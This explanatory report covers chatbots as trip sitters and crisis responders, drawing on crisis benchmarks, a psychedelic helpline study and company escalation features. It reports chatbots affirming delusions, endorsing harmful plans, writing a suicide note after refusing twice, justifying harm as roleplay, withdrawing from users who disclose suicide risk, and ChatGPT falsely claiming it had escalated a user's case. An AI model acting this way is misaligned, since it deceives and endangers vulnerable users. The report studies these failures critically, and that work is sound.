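A chatbot could help during a bad trip because the first response is simple. The MSD Manual, a medical reference work, recommends a quiet, dark room, calm talk and reassurance that the drug is causing the effects and that they will end. A chatbot can talk calmly, give that reassurance and suggest turning down the lights. It can also guide slow breathing or help with grounding, which means turning attention to something concrete, such as the feel of the floor. ChatGPT did roughly this for Peter in Alberta.

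If someone is already alone on a drug, a chatbot should be compared with having no help at all. A short message saying that the mushrooms are causing what they feel and that it will pass could stop a frightened person from running into the street. Nobody seems to have tested this by comparing distressed users who had a chatbot with similar people who didn't. The Johns Hopkins record supports reassurance, but the reassurance there came from monitors whom the volunteers already knew and trusted. Staff found that words could be of limited use in the most intense moments, and held the person's hand instead.

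The reassurance also has to be true. A chatbot can say when the effects will end only if it knows what the person took and when, and the person may be wrong about both. It could tell someone who took LSD but thinks it was psilocybin to expect relief after six hours, and that person could panic in the eighth hour because they think they are stuck. If the drug should have worn off yesterday, telling the person "this will pass" may delay help for mania or psychosis.

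A monitor reassures someone by attributing the strange feelings to the drug and saying when they will stop. ChatGPT also reassured Shah and Morrin's patient, repeatedly telling him that he wasn't broken, but it attributed the feelings to his unusual mind and told him he was expanding. This gave him no reason to want the feelings to stop.

### What do simulated trip reports show?

Researchers at the University of Haifa and Bar-Ilan University asked five models, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, to write as though they had taken psilocybin, LSD, DMT, ayahuasca or mescaline. Their preprint, *Can LLMs Get High?*, compares the models' 3,000 texts with 1,085 trip reports that people had posted on Erowid, a website about drugs. The study did not test chatbots as trip sitters.

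A program scored how similar in meaning the models' texts were to the human reports. The average similarity was 0.156 when the models had neutral instructions and 0.548 when they were told to simulate a trip. Scores on a questionnaire about mystical experience, which covers feelings such as unity and awe, rose from 0.046 to 0.748. The resemblance was closest for DMT, psilocybin and mescaline and weakest for ayahuasca, according to Marijuana Moment's *AI Models Like ChatGPT Can Generate ‘Convincingly Realistic’ Psychedelic Experiences*.

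These results show that models can write convincing trip reports, which isn't surprising, since their training text probably included many real ones. Some of the rise in similarity must come from asking for a text on the same subject. The results don't show that a model feels anything, and the researchers don't claim otherwise. One of them, Ziv Ben-Zion, clearly distinguishes mimicry from consciousness in VICE's *Researchers Tried to Get AI Chatbots High. The Results Were Predictably Stupid*.

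The results also don't show whether a model can look after someone on a drug. The models played the person having the trip, whereas a sitter has to notice what another person needs and often say very little. The scores didn't measure whether a model could calm someone, keep them indoors or spot an emergency.

The study is still relevant to safety because the researchers warn that people in altered states may take a fluent trip report as "empathetic, attuned, or indicative of shared experience". A chatbot with a custom persona could tell a user that it has been through the same thing, and a suggestible person might trust it more as a result. The simulated reports were also highly mystical whichever drug the researchers named. If a chatbot writes this way to a real user, it could suggest a cosmic meaning to someone who only feels sick and wants to know when the feeling will stop.

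## How well do current models respond to people in crisis?

Current models usually recognize that a user is in crisis and rarely reply with anything harmful. They do worse at calming the person down and directing them to the right help, and some get worse as a conversation goes on. Most of this evidence comes from tests with simulated users who are suicidal, manic or psychotic. None of the tests described here includes a simulated user on a drug.

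### How DistressBench scores a reply

The most detailed recent test is Scale AI's *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), which evaluated 25 models on 718 conversations about suicide, self-harm and related crises. Licensed clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's messages, which cover 23 kinds of situation, including suicide planning, grief and psychosis. The user sends a single message in 299 conversations and three in nearly all the others.

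Each conversation has its own checklist of about ten things a good reply should do. A model drafted most of the checklists from clinicians' notes, but the clinicians reworded 88.5% of the draft criteria and added many more. They also weighted each criterion from 1 to 20 by how much it matters in that situation. Three other models vote on whether the reply meets each criterion. The score is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight.

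Suppose a user hints at suicide and the checklist has three criteria: recognize the possible suicidal thinking (weight 10), give the number of the 988 crisis line (weight 18) and suggest a step that could calm the person now (weight 12). A reply recognizes the danger and suggests slow breathing, but says only "consider talking to a professional". It scores

(10 × 1 + 18 × 0 + 12 × 1) ÷ (10 + 18 + 12) = 22 ÷ 40 = 55%.

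A model's overall score is its average across all 718 conversations, each run three times. Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 scored highest, at 88.4%. Claude Opus 4.8 had the median score, 71.4%. OpenAI's best model in the test, GPT-5.6 Terra, scored 76.4%, and Google's best, Gemini 3.7 Flash, scored 68.9%. The test did not include the newest flagship models (Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4).

Model replies scored 98.7% after revision by clinicians who could see the checklist. This shows that a reply can meet nearly all the criteria, but not that a therapist would do so unaided.

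The scores vary widely by skill.

| What the reply should do | Median model | Best model for that skill |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid shaming or lecturing | 98.2% | 99.2% |
| Avoid harmful suggestions | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| Show empathy without flattery | 85.2% | 96.9% |
| Recognize the distress and what kind it is | 82.5% | 93.3% |
| Give suitable crisis resources | 70.3% | 86.6% |
| De-escalate, with practical steps to reduce distress | 46.0% | 74.6% |
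| Say that it is not a clinician or a substitute for care | 8.3% | 84.6% |

Models do best at avoiding harmful replies, so a test that checked only for those would make most of them look nearly perfect. They are weaker at de-escalation, the skill that someone panicking on a psychedelic would need most. The median model meets fewer than half of the de-escalation criteria by weight.

The low score for disclaimers matters less. The model that drafted the checklists put a disclaimer criterion in every one by default, and leaving these criteria out raises scores by at most about four points without changing the models' ranking.

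### Recognizing a crisis without fully acting on it

Models often recognize a crisis but leave out some of the help the clinicians wanted. Rein and colleagues looked at the 36,337 scored conversations in which a model met every criterion for recognizing the crisis. In 35.3% of them, the model missed at least one criterion about resources. The rate was 15.9% for the best model and 69.6% for the worst. The reply in the example above would count as a miss because it recognized the danger but didn't give the crisis line's number.

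Even in the third of conversations that were incomplete, most users in obvious danger got some help. In 94.5% of a random sample of 200 of these conversations, the model encouraged the user to contact a crisis line, the emergency services, a professional or someone they trusted. It offered no such route in the other 11 (5.5%). That rate would amount to about 2% of all the conversations in which the model fully recognized the crisis.

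The gap between the two figures has two main causes. First, many replies gave general advice where the clinicians wanted a particular service or safety step. Second, the judges scored only the last reply, and in 21% of the sampled conversations with several messages, the model had suggested a source of help earlier but didn't repeat it. Someone who can scroll up may not need the repetition, but someone who is confused or intoxicated might.

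Models did only slightly better when the danger was more immediate. They averaged 70.0% when the user was planning to harm themselves and 71.9% when the user was already acting on the plan.

Most of the omissions don't seem to come from inability. In a follow-up experiment, the researchers showed models their own incomplete reply next to one that met the missing criterion. For 85% of the lost weight, the model could tell which reply met the criterion once it saw the wording, but still didn't choose that reply as the better message. Style probably explains part of this, because models chose the more complete reply more often when another model had written it. The models' preference could also sometimes be right, since a shorter reply may suit some people better, but the experiment can't show which reply would help more.

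Claude Fable 5 returned an empty final reply in 7.5% of attempts, apparently because a filter blocked its answer. The rate was 34.2% with users whose distress was escalating and 13.0% with psychotic users, but only 0.8% with users planning suicide. Its successor, Fable 5.1, returned an empty reply in 1.7% of attempts. The researchers reached the models through a developer connection and couldn't tell who ran the filter, so people using the Claude app may not have had this problem. Still, a filter that reacts to agitation could also block replies to someone having a bad trip.

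### How far to trust these scores

The judges seem reliable on individual criteria. They agreed with clinicians slightly more than the clinicians agreed with one another, and a second panel of judges ranked the models almost identically. It is less certain that a higher score means a better reply. Replies that clinicians said they would send met 66.5% of the criteria, only slightly more than the 58.2% for replies they wouldn't send. The clinicians also hardly agreed on which replies to send.

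Length also affects the score, because a longer reply has more chances to meet a criterion. The median final reply from Muse Spark 1.2 was 747 words, against 320 for the typical model. When Rein and colleagues adjusted for length, Muse Spark 1.2 dropped from first place to seventh. The adjustment may be too harsh, since a safety plan takes many words. But few people could read 747 words at the height of an LSD trip, and DistressBench doesn't generally reward brevity. Length has less effect on the finding about incomplete help, because the rate was nearly the same for short and long replies.

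DistressBench's users are also invented, its conversations are in English, and the resources models are expected to suggest are American. Stamatis and Hull (2026) warn that nobody knows how closely simulated test sets resemble real conversations. Both work for Slingshot AI, which makes a mental health chatbot, but their warning applies to DistressBench too.

### Simulated suicidal users

DistressBench fixes the user's messages in advance, so the user can't react to what the model says. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a second model to play the user. Clinicians helped create 100 characters, who differ in age, isolation, suicide risk and how openly they talk about it. Ten have no suicide risk, which helps show whether a chatbot finds risk where there is none. The recommended test runs two conversations per character, of up to 30 turns each.

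A judge model then answers up to 35 mostly yes-or-no questions about each conversation. They cover whether the chatbot noticed signs of risk, asked about them, guided the user to human care, was supportive and was honest about its limits. For each skill, the judge checks for the most serious failures first and stops when it finds one. Unlike a single score, the results show what went wrong.

Rein and colleagues report that a team including several of VERA-MH's creators used it to test ten general-purpose models. The models were best at detecting risk, but none scored above 30 out of 100 for guiding the user to human care. This can't be compared directly with the 70.3% for resources in DistressBench, which gives partial credit. But the same pattern appeared in both tests, which use different conversations and scoring, so it probably isn't a quirk of either one.

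The simulated users are a weak point. Early versions wrote tidy paragraphs and thanked the chatbot profusely, until the developers changed the users' instructions. Clinicians who checked the conversations for *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) found the users mostly realistic. However, the users talked about their risk exactly as openly as instructed only a minority of the time, though the mismatch was usually small. This matters because people who hide their intentions are among the hardest to help. VERA-MH also scores only the chatbot's text, so its results don't account for a pop-up with a crisis number or a human reviewer who steps in.

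In August 2026, Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, published a much larger test. It simulated more than 50,000 conversations between 77 model versions and users who were suicidal, psychotic or manic. OpenAI and Anthropic supplied anonymized information about how people use their chatbots, which made the simulations more realistic. The models dated from May 2024 to July 2026, and the newer ones responded much better to obvious crises.

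Models still struggled when signs of danger appeared within another request, such as one for a story or roleplay about suicide. *AI safety gaps* (Fried and Mills, 2026) reports that most models were too willing to help with farewell notes, even when the user was clearly distressed. This weakness is worrying for the uses this report covers, because someone who asks a chatbot to play a spirit guide has also turned a conversation about their own state into a roleplay.

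### Simulated and real delusions

Mania and psychosis seem harder for models than other conditions. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) had a model play users with depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder or insecure attachment. Each user also had a goal, such as getting a belief confirmed or making an extreme state sound admirable. The model tried to provoke a failure from the chatbot in up to ten exchanges, and another model rated the chatbot from 1 (no concern) to 10 (clearly harmful).

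Across nine models, ratings were worst with psychotic and manic users, and worsened fastest with them as the conversation continued. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, with an average of 1.02 (lower is better). GPT-5 was second with 3.02, and Grok 4 did worst. But Claude models had also played the user and the judge. When GPT-5 took over those roles, Sonnet 4.5's average rose to 1.9, which is still low but shows that the score depends partly on which model does the testing. All nine models are now old.

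*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) used real conversations instead. These came from 18 people who said that chatbots had harmed them, and were part of the same collection of chat logs that showed chatbots affirming distorted beliefs. The researchers took 589 stretches of conversation, usually about 20 messages long, and had newer models write the chatbot's next reply in each. A judge model then checked the replies for 16 behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion or telling the user that their ideas have grand significance.

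The judge's checks for delusional behaviour came back positive 15.6% of the time for GPT-5.4, a large improvement on the 50.3% for GPT-4o when rerun on the same conversations. The rate in the original chats, where GPT-4o wrote most of the replies, was 86.2%. Comparing GPT-5.4 with that figure exaggerates the progress, because the researchers deliberately chose stretches where the original chatbot behaved badly.

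Other models improved less. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 64.1%, worse than the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Claude Opus 4.7 behaved as though it had a close relationship with the user about twice as often as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 (27.0% against 13.6%). More reasoning before the reply didn't clearly help either. One Qwen model frequently justified harmful replies in its written reasoning by treating the conversation as fiction or roleplay.

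### What has changed since the 2025 studies?

Two well-known studies from 2025 describe chatbots that are now out of date. In *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots*, Scholich, Barr and colleagues (2025) at Stanford University gave the same two scripted cases to 17 therapists and to chatbots from May 2024. One script progressed to suicidal thoughts. The chatbots wrote about 1,415 words on average and the therapists about 390. The therapists asked for more detail nearly twice as often, while the chatbots made more than twice as many suggestions. The researchers concluded that general-purpose chatbots were unsafe for such conversations, particularly in a crisis.

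In *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents*, Clark (2025) posed as three troubled teenagers in conversations with ten therapy, companion and general-purpose chatbots. Each teenager proposed two bad ideas, and the chatbots endorsed 19 of the 60 proposals (32%). Nine of the ten supported a depressed girl's plan to stay in her room for a month and talk to no humans. Four supported a manic boy who wanted to leave school because God had told him to start a street mission. Three agreed when the girl spoke of joining her AI friends "in eternity", though they may not have understood that she meant suicide.

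ChatGPT and Gemini each endorsed only one idea, while the companion chatbots Nomi and Replika endorsed five and three, respectively. The newer tests described here mostly cover models from the large developers, so they can't show whether companion chatbots have improved as much.

The direct evidence of progress comes from tests of old and new models on the same conversations. Transluce and Moore et al. both ran such tests and found that the newer models gave fewer of the worst replies. The Stanford criticism that chatbots advise too much and ask too little may still apply, and DistressBench could encourage this habit because its checklists reward concrete steps. A therapist who replied with one short, well-chosen question might score badly.

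The companies have published some results of their own. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues, 2026) describes an OpenAI test from October 2025 that used conversations of up to 40 turns about suicide and self-harm. The August 2025 version of GPT-5 gave fewer good replies as the conversation got longer, while the October version was more stable. In December 2025 Anthropic published results from conversations that apparently ran to 15 turns, but it gave only overall rates, so readers can't tell whether Claude's replies got worse as the conversations went on. Both sets of results are about a year old and cover models the companies have since replaced. For Google's models, the outside tests are more informative.

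### Why test the whole conversation?

A model can do well on single replies and still be dangerous over a long conversation. Suppose it gives a dangerous reply to 1 message in 100, at random. A three-message test would have about a 3% chance of catching a dangerous reply, but a user who sent 100 messages would have about a 63% chance of receiving at least one.

In real conversations, a model's errors are not independent of each other, because each reply becomes part of the input for the next. Moore and colleagues found that when they added 350 earlier messages, the rate at which models failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. Longer histories also made replies slightly more delusional, but had no clear effect on sycophancy.

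Weilnhammer and colleagues showed experimentally that a single reply can affect later ones. They found the first seriously concerning reply in each conversation, replaced it with a calmer one and let the conversation continue. The chatbot's replies were then about 0.4 points less concerning on the ten-point scale for at least the next five exchanges. The effect is modest, but it suggests that catching the first bad reply helps more than catching a much later one.

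DistressBench has a separate set of 20 long conversations, each with about 40 exchanges, in which testers tried to make an older, lightweight Gemini model fail. They succeeded in 18. The most common failure was sycophancy during a crisis (15 conversations), followed by encouraging emotional dependence and reinforcing psychosis (10 each). The results show that a persistent user could get past that model's safeguards, but they are weak evidence about other models or ordinary users, because only one model was tested and half of the conversations were about psychosis.

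Morrin and colleagues argue that researchers should track how risk develops from one message to the next. They point out that harmful spirals often run to hundreds of exchanges over days or weeks, far longer than most tests. Some of ChatGPT's replies to Shah and Morrin's patient, such as the advice to sleep, would have passed a test of single replies.

The main obstacle is measurement. When Rein and colleagues asked three clinicians to rate the safety of individual replies within a conversation, the clinicians' agreement was barely better than chance (0.03 on a scale where 1 is perfect). They agreed fairly well (0.64) when they applied a specific checklist to the final reply. Tracking risk message by message will probably require equally specific questions, such as whether the chatbot has just confirmed a false belief.

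Morrin and colleagues note that two people can write similar messages in very different states of mind, so even a perfect reading of the text would be incomplete. They propose asking users how certain they feel and whether they want to keep going, then finding out how they slept and what they did next. They also want researchers to study how chatbots end difficult conversations, because a sudden refusal may feel like a therapist walking out. In 2026, Sentio reported a related problem in a chatbot that withdrew as users disclosed more suicide risk. A test that counts every refusal as safe would reward that behaviour.

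### Are answers about drugs accurate?

Someone asking about drugs needs correct facts as well as a kind reply, and there is much less evidence on whether models get the facts right. HRIPBench, a 2025 benchmark, tests models on harm reduction questions, including the risks of combining drugs. Leading models of the time still made mistakes on it, some of them dangerous.

The most relevant physicians' study covered general medicine. SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026) describes how 16 physicians rated 888 answers from four models to 222 questions of the kind patients ask. They judged 21.6% of Claude's answers problematic and 5% unsafe, compared with 13.5% unsafe for GPT-4o. These rates may not apply to questions about drugs, and GPT-4o is an old model.

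In Clark's study, all ten chatbots opposed the manic boy's plan to try cocaine. That is reassuring, but the question was easy. It would be harder to respond well to a user who asks whether mushrooms are safe with "my usual meds" and doesn't mention that one of them is lithium. The chatbot would need to ask which medicines the person takes, and a benchmark of complete, clearly worded questions can't test whether it would do so.

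### What would a test with an intoxicated user need?

A test could start with two users, one on LSD and one manic, who send the same first message. The model would earn points for asking questions that tell them apart, and lose points for promising either user that the feeling will soon pass without first establishing the cause. A third user, sober and merely enthusiastic about philosophy, would show whether the model treats every strange remark as an emergency.

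The drug's effects on the simulated user would also need to begin, peak and wear off over realistic times, with long gaps between some messages. Some users should be wrong about what they took or when. Others should ask the model halfway through to drop its warnings and speak as a guide, or develop chest pain, or stop replying. The users' beliefs should shift with the model's replies, because suggestibility is a large part of the danger. The scoring would have to reward short replies.

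Making such users realistic would be difficult. *AI Psychosis* (2026) built simulated users from real people's online posts, each imitating a particular person's style and concerns. Posted trip reports could serve the same purpose, but people mostly write them once they are sober and can tell the story in order. Chat logs written during a trip and donated with consent would be a better model. Clinicians and experienced trip sitters could then check whether the simulated messages resemble the real ones, including the misspelt and half-finished ones.

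## When should a chatbot bring in another person?

A chatbot should bring in another person when the user needs something a conversation can't supply, such as a medical check or someone to keep them away from a balcony. Psychedelic clinics arrange for this help before anyone takes a drug. Most chatbots can only urge the user to contact someone. The few features that alert another person are new and have almost no published results.

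### How supervised care escalates

Staff in a psychedelic trial start with reassurance, which usually works. If it doesn't, one monitor can stay with the participant while the other phones the physician on call, who can examine the participant and decide whether to give medicine. Johnson and colleagues at Johns Hopkins regard medicine as a last resort for psychological distress. They prefer a benzodiazepine, which reduces anxiety, and keep antipsychotics for a psychosis that staff can't manage otherwise. The next step is to call an ambulance. In a medical emergency, such as a seizure, staff should skip the early steps.

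A chatbot can reassure a user or tell them to call an ambulance, but it can't provide any care between those two. It shouldn't suggest a sedative, because the user may have drunk alcohol or taken an opioid, and the combination can stop their breathing.

At some festivals, groups such as the Zendo Project and Kosmicare offer intermediate support outside a clinic, looking after frightened people on site, often near a medical team. *Designing evaluation infrastructure for psychedelic harm reduction at events* cites preliminary data suggesting that this can keep some people with milder problems out of hospital, which would free emergency staff for sicker patients. In California, emergency visits and hospital stays linked to hallucinogens rose by more than half between 2016 and 2022.

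### Which signs call for which kind of help?

Fear on a psychedelic is common and usually passes, but it can look like a more serious problem. The table distinguishes this fear from situations where waiting is dangerous.

| Situation | Typical signs | Who should help |
|---|---|---|
| Frightening but probably passing | Fear, crying or strange visions in someone who can answer questions, is in a safe place and has no worrying physical symptoms | A sober friend or a psychedelic support line |
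| Medical danger | A seizure, chest pain, trouble breathing, fainting or being impossible to wake, or a very hot body with confusion or stiff muscles | Emergency services, immediately |
| Danger to self or others | Suicidal thoughts, threats, or a plan to drive or climb something | A crisis line and someone in the room, or emergency services if the danger is immediate |
| A state that has outlasted the drug | Days of little sleep, racing thoughts or fixed, strange beliefs | A doctor or emergency department the same day |

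Overheating is a particular danger with MDMA, especially after hours of dancing in a hot room. It can also be a sign of serotonin toxicity, which some drug combinations cause. Chest pain is harder to interpret because panic can also cause a tight chest and a pounding heart. A doctor can run an ECG, but a chatbot has only the user's description, so it should treat chest pain as an emergency even though many cases will turn out to be panic.

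Someone who loses consciousness can't type, so the chatbot needs to find out early whether anyone nearby could come over. If a friend is typing, the chatbot can ask them to check whether the person is breathing and can be woken.

### What happens on a psychedelic support line?

The closest human equivalent of a chatbot trip sitter is the Fireside Project's Psychedelic Support Line, a free American phone and text service. Like a chatbot, its volunteers can't see the caller or take a pulse. In October 2026, *Science Advances* published an analysis of 25,419 contacts with the line between April 2021 and February 2026. Fireside's founder, Joshua White, was on the research team. About two-thirds of the contacts were voice calls and the rest text exchanges, according to *What 25,000 conversations with a psychedelic helpline show about who seeks help* (Dolan, 2026). Half lasted about six minutes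 or less, but some very long ones raised the average to nearly 29 minutes.

Fireside Project's *Research* reports that 40.2% of contacts came from people who were on a drug at the time, and 32.1% from people making sense of an earlier experience. Among callers whose setting the volunteer recorded, 66.3% were alone. Only 9.8% said it was their first time with psychedelics. Psychiatric diagnoses came up in 7,826 conversations, and in 60.5% of these the caller reported having at least one. In 2.4% the caller reported schizophrenia, which would have kept them out of most trials. The diagnosis figures are probably too high for callers as a whole, because volunteers don't ask everyone the same questions and a diagnosis is more likely to come up if the caller has one.

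Between 46% and 50% of the people who called during a drug experience were in distress, depending on the drug, compared with 32% to 39% of those who called afterwards. Distress rates did not differ significantly between drugs once the researchers accounted for timing. Because about half of the people who called during an experience were not in distress, a chatbot that treated every such message as an emergency would often be wrong.

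The lower figure for later callers doesn't show that anyone calmed down, because the two groups are different people. *Reducing the Harms of Nonclinical Psychedelics Use Through a Peer-Support Telephone Helpline*, a 2023 pilot study, provides better evidence of change. It used a survey that Fireside texts to callers a day after the conversation. Dolan reports that the line helped reduce distress for roughly two-thirds of callers and may have kept some away from the emergency services. But the study had no comparison group, and frightened people often calm down anyway as the drug wears off. In the newer data, 86.6% of respondents said they would definitely call again, but only 10.9% of contacts led to a completed survey, and callers who ended up in hospital may have been less likely to fill it in.

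Volunteers escalated in only 51 of 15,475 contacts about the five main drugs, or about 1 in 300. The rate was highest for cannabis, at 0.65% (13 of 2,004), compared with 0.28% for psilocybin (26 of 9,348). The share of callers who needed emergency help may have been higher. Another 11.6% of all contacts were outside the line's scope, including medical crises that volunteers redirected to 911 or 988. Some of those callers may never have mentioned a drug, in which case the 1 in 300 figure excludes them. The figure also counts only escalations, so it misses anyone who hid a symptom or collapsed after hanging up.

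The volunteers complete 50 hours of training, and their role is deliberately limited to emotional support. Fireside Project's *Psychedelic Support Line* says they don't do medical assessments, even if they are doctors. They direct medical emergencies to 911 and suicidal callers to 988. *Scientists Analyzed Thousands of Psychedelic Trips. They Found Something Disturbing* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that they connect the most urgent callers with emergency services. This referral rule would suit a chatbot well because it doesn't require diagnosing a caller remotely.

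The line is still running and now receives over 1,000 calls a month, according to Fireside, but it is open only 12 hours a day. When Filter's *Psychedelic Support Hotline Shows Promising Harm Reduction Outcomes* described the service, it closed at 11 p.m. Pacific time, which is 2 a.m. in New York. A chatbot that recommends the line without checking its hours could leave a frightened person in New York calling at 3 a.m. with no one to answer.

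The nearest person isn't always the right one to involve. Fireside volunteers classed 43 conversations as reports of abuse by a facilitator, often in ceremonies with plant drugs such as ayahuasca. Ferreira writes that some callers said the person in charge had deliberately given them extra doses without their consent. Telling these callers to find their guide would be dangerous. Most of them contacted the line after the experience, and Fireside doesn't investigate the reports, so the number is weak evidence of how common such abuse is.

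### What do companies do now?

OpenAI has described its arrangements in the most detail, so most public information is about ChatGPT.

| Feature | What sets it off | Who is told | Known results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis-line card | Signs of suicide risk or self-harm | Nobody | No figures on how many people call |
| Switch to another model | A sensitive conversation | Nobody | No separate figures |
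| Trusted Contact | A serious self-harm concern, confirmed by a reviewer | One adult chosen by the user | "Good adoption", no numbers |
| Parental alert | Signs of acute distress on a linked teenager's account | A parent or guardian | Two alerts in an outside test of 450 prompts |
| Police referral | A threat to others, confirmed by a reviewer | Police | Over 200 referrals in three months, outcomes unknown |

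Showing the user a card with a phone number doesn't bring in another person, and neither does switching models, which only changes the program that replies. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it was switching models for some sensitive conversations. Either feature could help, but a card leaves the hardest step, making the call, to the user.

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that lets an adult user name one other adult, who has a week to accept. If automated monitoring later detects a serious self-harm concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways for the user to reach out first. A trained reviewer then reads the case. If the reviewer agrees that the danger may be serious, the contact gets a short message, without any of the chat, saying that self-harm came up and asking them to check in. OpenAI acknowledges that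 an alert may not reflect what the user is going through.

OpenAI aims to review each case within an hour, which is slow in a crisis, since suicidal thoughts can appear as little as 15 minutes before an attempt. As OpenAI describes it, ChatGPT's crisis feature responds to self-harm, so a user who has stopped sleeping and believes they are a prophet might never trigger it. The feature is also not much use to someone who first hears of it during a crisis. Chatterjee (2026), in *NPR looked for ChatGPT's new crisis feature. It's hard to find*, reported that setting it up could be difficult for a person in that state.

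While still sober, someone planning to take a psychedelic could choose a person for the chatbot to contact, much as trial participants agree before a session on what touch is acceptable. If that person knew about the plan, they could also check in at an agreed time without waiting for the chatbot to alert them.

Parental alerts work in a similar way, but the best outside test of them raises doubts. Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that reviews technology for families, sent ChatGPT 450 prompts and saw two alerts, according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026). OpenAI disputes the findings. Some of the prompts may not have justified an alert, so the results don't give a failure rate. Still, parents could be badly mistaken if they assume their child is safe because they haven't received an alert.

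Alerts that need human review depend on having enough reviewers. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that can't keep up with the disturbing messages.

### When do companies call the police?

Under the OpenAI policy that Gizmodo described in 2025, ChatGPT steered suicidal users towards help, while plans to hurt someone else went to human reviewers, who could report an imminent threat to the police.

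A mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, showed how hard it is to set the threshold for telling the police. In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged an account, and the company banned it after human review. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, OpenAI said it hadn't seen the "credible and imminent planning" that would have justified telling the police. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that, according to police, the account's owner killed eight people and injured about 25 in February 2026. OpenAI later said it would have referred the case to the police under its revised rules, The Logic reported. With a lower threshold, companies would report more cases like this one, but also more people who would never have hurt anyone, including some who are psychotic and frightened.

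OpenAI made over 200 police referrals between July and September 2026 but gave no baseline for comparison (Rijo, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, 2026). It also gave no breakdown (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits*, 2026), so outsiders can't tell how many referrals prevented violence and how many sent officers to the home of someone who was merely unwell. Regular reports should begin in early 2027.

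The company also plans to let ChatGPT end chats in which a user fixates on violence. This might interrupt a dangerous escalation, but it would also end a conversation that could have led the person to get help. Banning the Tumbler Ridge account had the same drawback.

Much less is known about other companies. Brinsa (2026) says in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* that Anthropic reported two Claude conversations to the police within six weeks and has published no threshold for doing so. One of the users had allegedly threatened the company's chief executive.

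### Sophie Rottenberg and "Harry"

Sophie Rottenberg, who died by suicide in February 2025, had used a prompt from Reddit to make ChatGPT act as a therapist called Harry. According to WKBW, the prompt included instructions to keep everything private and not to refer her to professionals. ChatGPT recommended professional help and the 988 line anyway, but nobody knows whether she called.

Rottenberg's mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, quotes from her daughter's chats with ChatGPT in The New York Times' *What My Daughter Told ChatGPT Before She Took Her Life* (2025). Around early November, Rottenberg told ChatGPT that she planned to kill herself after Thanksgiving. It urged her to reach out to someone right away. She also wrote that she didn't intend to tell anyone else. NPR reports that when she later asked for help with a suicide note, ChatGPT refused twice and wrote one the third time.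 By then her own words had made the danger obvious, but no other person knew about it.

Reiley asks whether the chatbot should have been able to report the danger, as a human therapist might have done, but she accepts that nobody can know whether being forced into hospital would have kept her daughter, Rottenberg, alive. She also suspects that fear of being hospitalised may have led Rottenberg to hide her thoughts from her real therapist. If ChatGPT had been known to report people, Rottenberg might have hidden her thoughts from it too.

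Rottenberg told her parents in December that she was suicidal, but she described the crisis as temporary and told them not to worry. Trusted Contact's short message leaves out what the user wrote, so it might have given them little more information than she did. If she had named one of them as her contact, the message could have reached that parent a month earlier. But a user so determined to keep her thoughts private may well not have named either parent.

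Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who read the chats for NPR, thought ChatGPT should have explored why Rottenberg didn't want to tell her therapist. Even without an alert system, the chatbot could have helped her work out what to say and to whom. That might have been easier to act on than the long lists of advice it gave her, which Reiley thinks were easy to ignore. DistressBench found that newer models often recognized a crisis but left out some of the help clinicians wanted.

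### Allan Brooks and the report that never existed

ChatGPT has also falsely told a user that it had alerted someone. In May 2025 it spent weeks encouraging Allan Brooks's belief that he had discovered serious weaknesses in the internet and that the world's fate was in his hands. When he realized what had happened, he asked it to report the conversation to OpenAI. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, analysed more than a million words of the episode with Brooks's permission in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025).

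ChatGPT told Brooks it would "escalate this conversation internally". When he doubted this, it said it had also triggered a review manually. A few hours later it said the conversation was awaiting human review as a high-severity incident. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT had no way to start such a review and couldn't see whether an automatic system had flagged anything, a finding also reported by Fortune (2025). Even Adler, who knew how these products worked, said he could sympathize with someone the model had led astray.

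Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support staff and described severe psychological harm, but this route to a real person failed as well. The staff replied with instructions for changing what ChatGPT called him and what it remembered. When he asked for his case to go to a safety or legal team, he got another generic message.

By this point Brooks had recovered enough to complain. A suicidal user who receives the same false promise might stop looking for help because they think someone is coming. Adler mentions another distressed user, who believed that ChatGPT was passing his messages to OpenAI's executives and died in a confrontation with police in April 2025. False promises may be harder to spot now that Trusted Contact exists, because a statement that someone may be notified can be true for one user and false for another. The chatbot needs reliable information about which features are switched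 on for each user, and should never say that help is on its way unless a person or a working system has confirmed it.

### What can go wrong when a company does escalate?

Most flags for rare dangers are false alarms, as the earlier calculation showed, and a mistaken message to a relative can reveal something private or start a family argument. Holly Wilcox, a suicide prevention researcher at Johns Hopkins, told NPR that Trusted Contact could add stress before it sends any alert, if the person the user chooses doesn't accept the invitation.

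Police visits carry the greatest risk. An officer may mistake a person's inability to follow instructions while on LSD for defiance, and the person may think the officer is part of a hallucination. The risk is worth taking when there is a fire, a weapon or a suicide attempt in progress. It is much harder to justify when the user is frightened but physically well and willing to let a friend come over.

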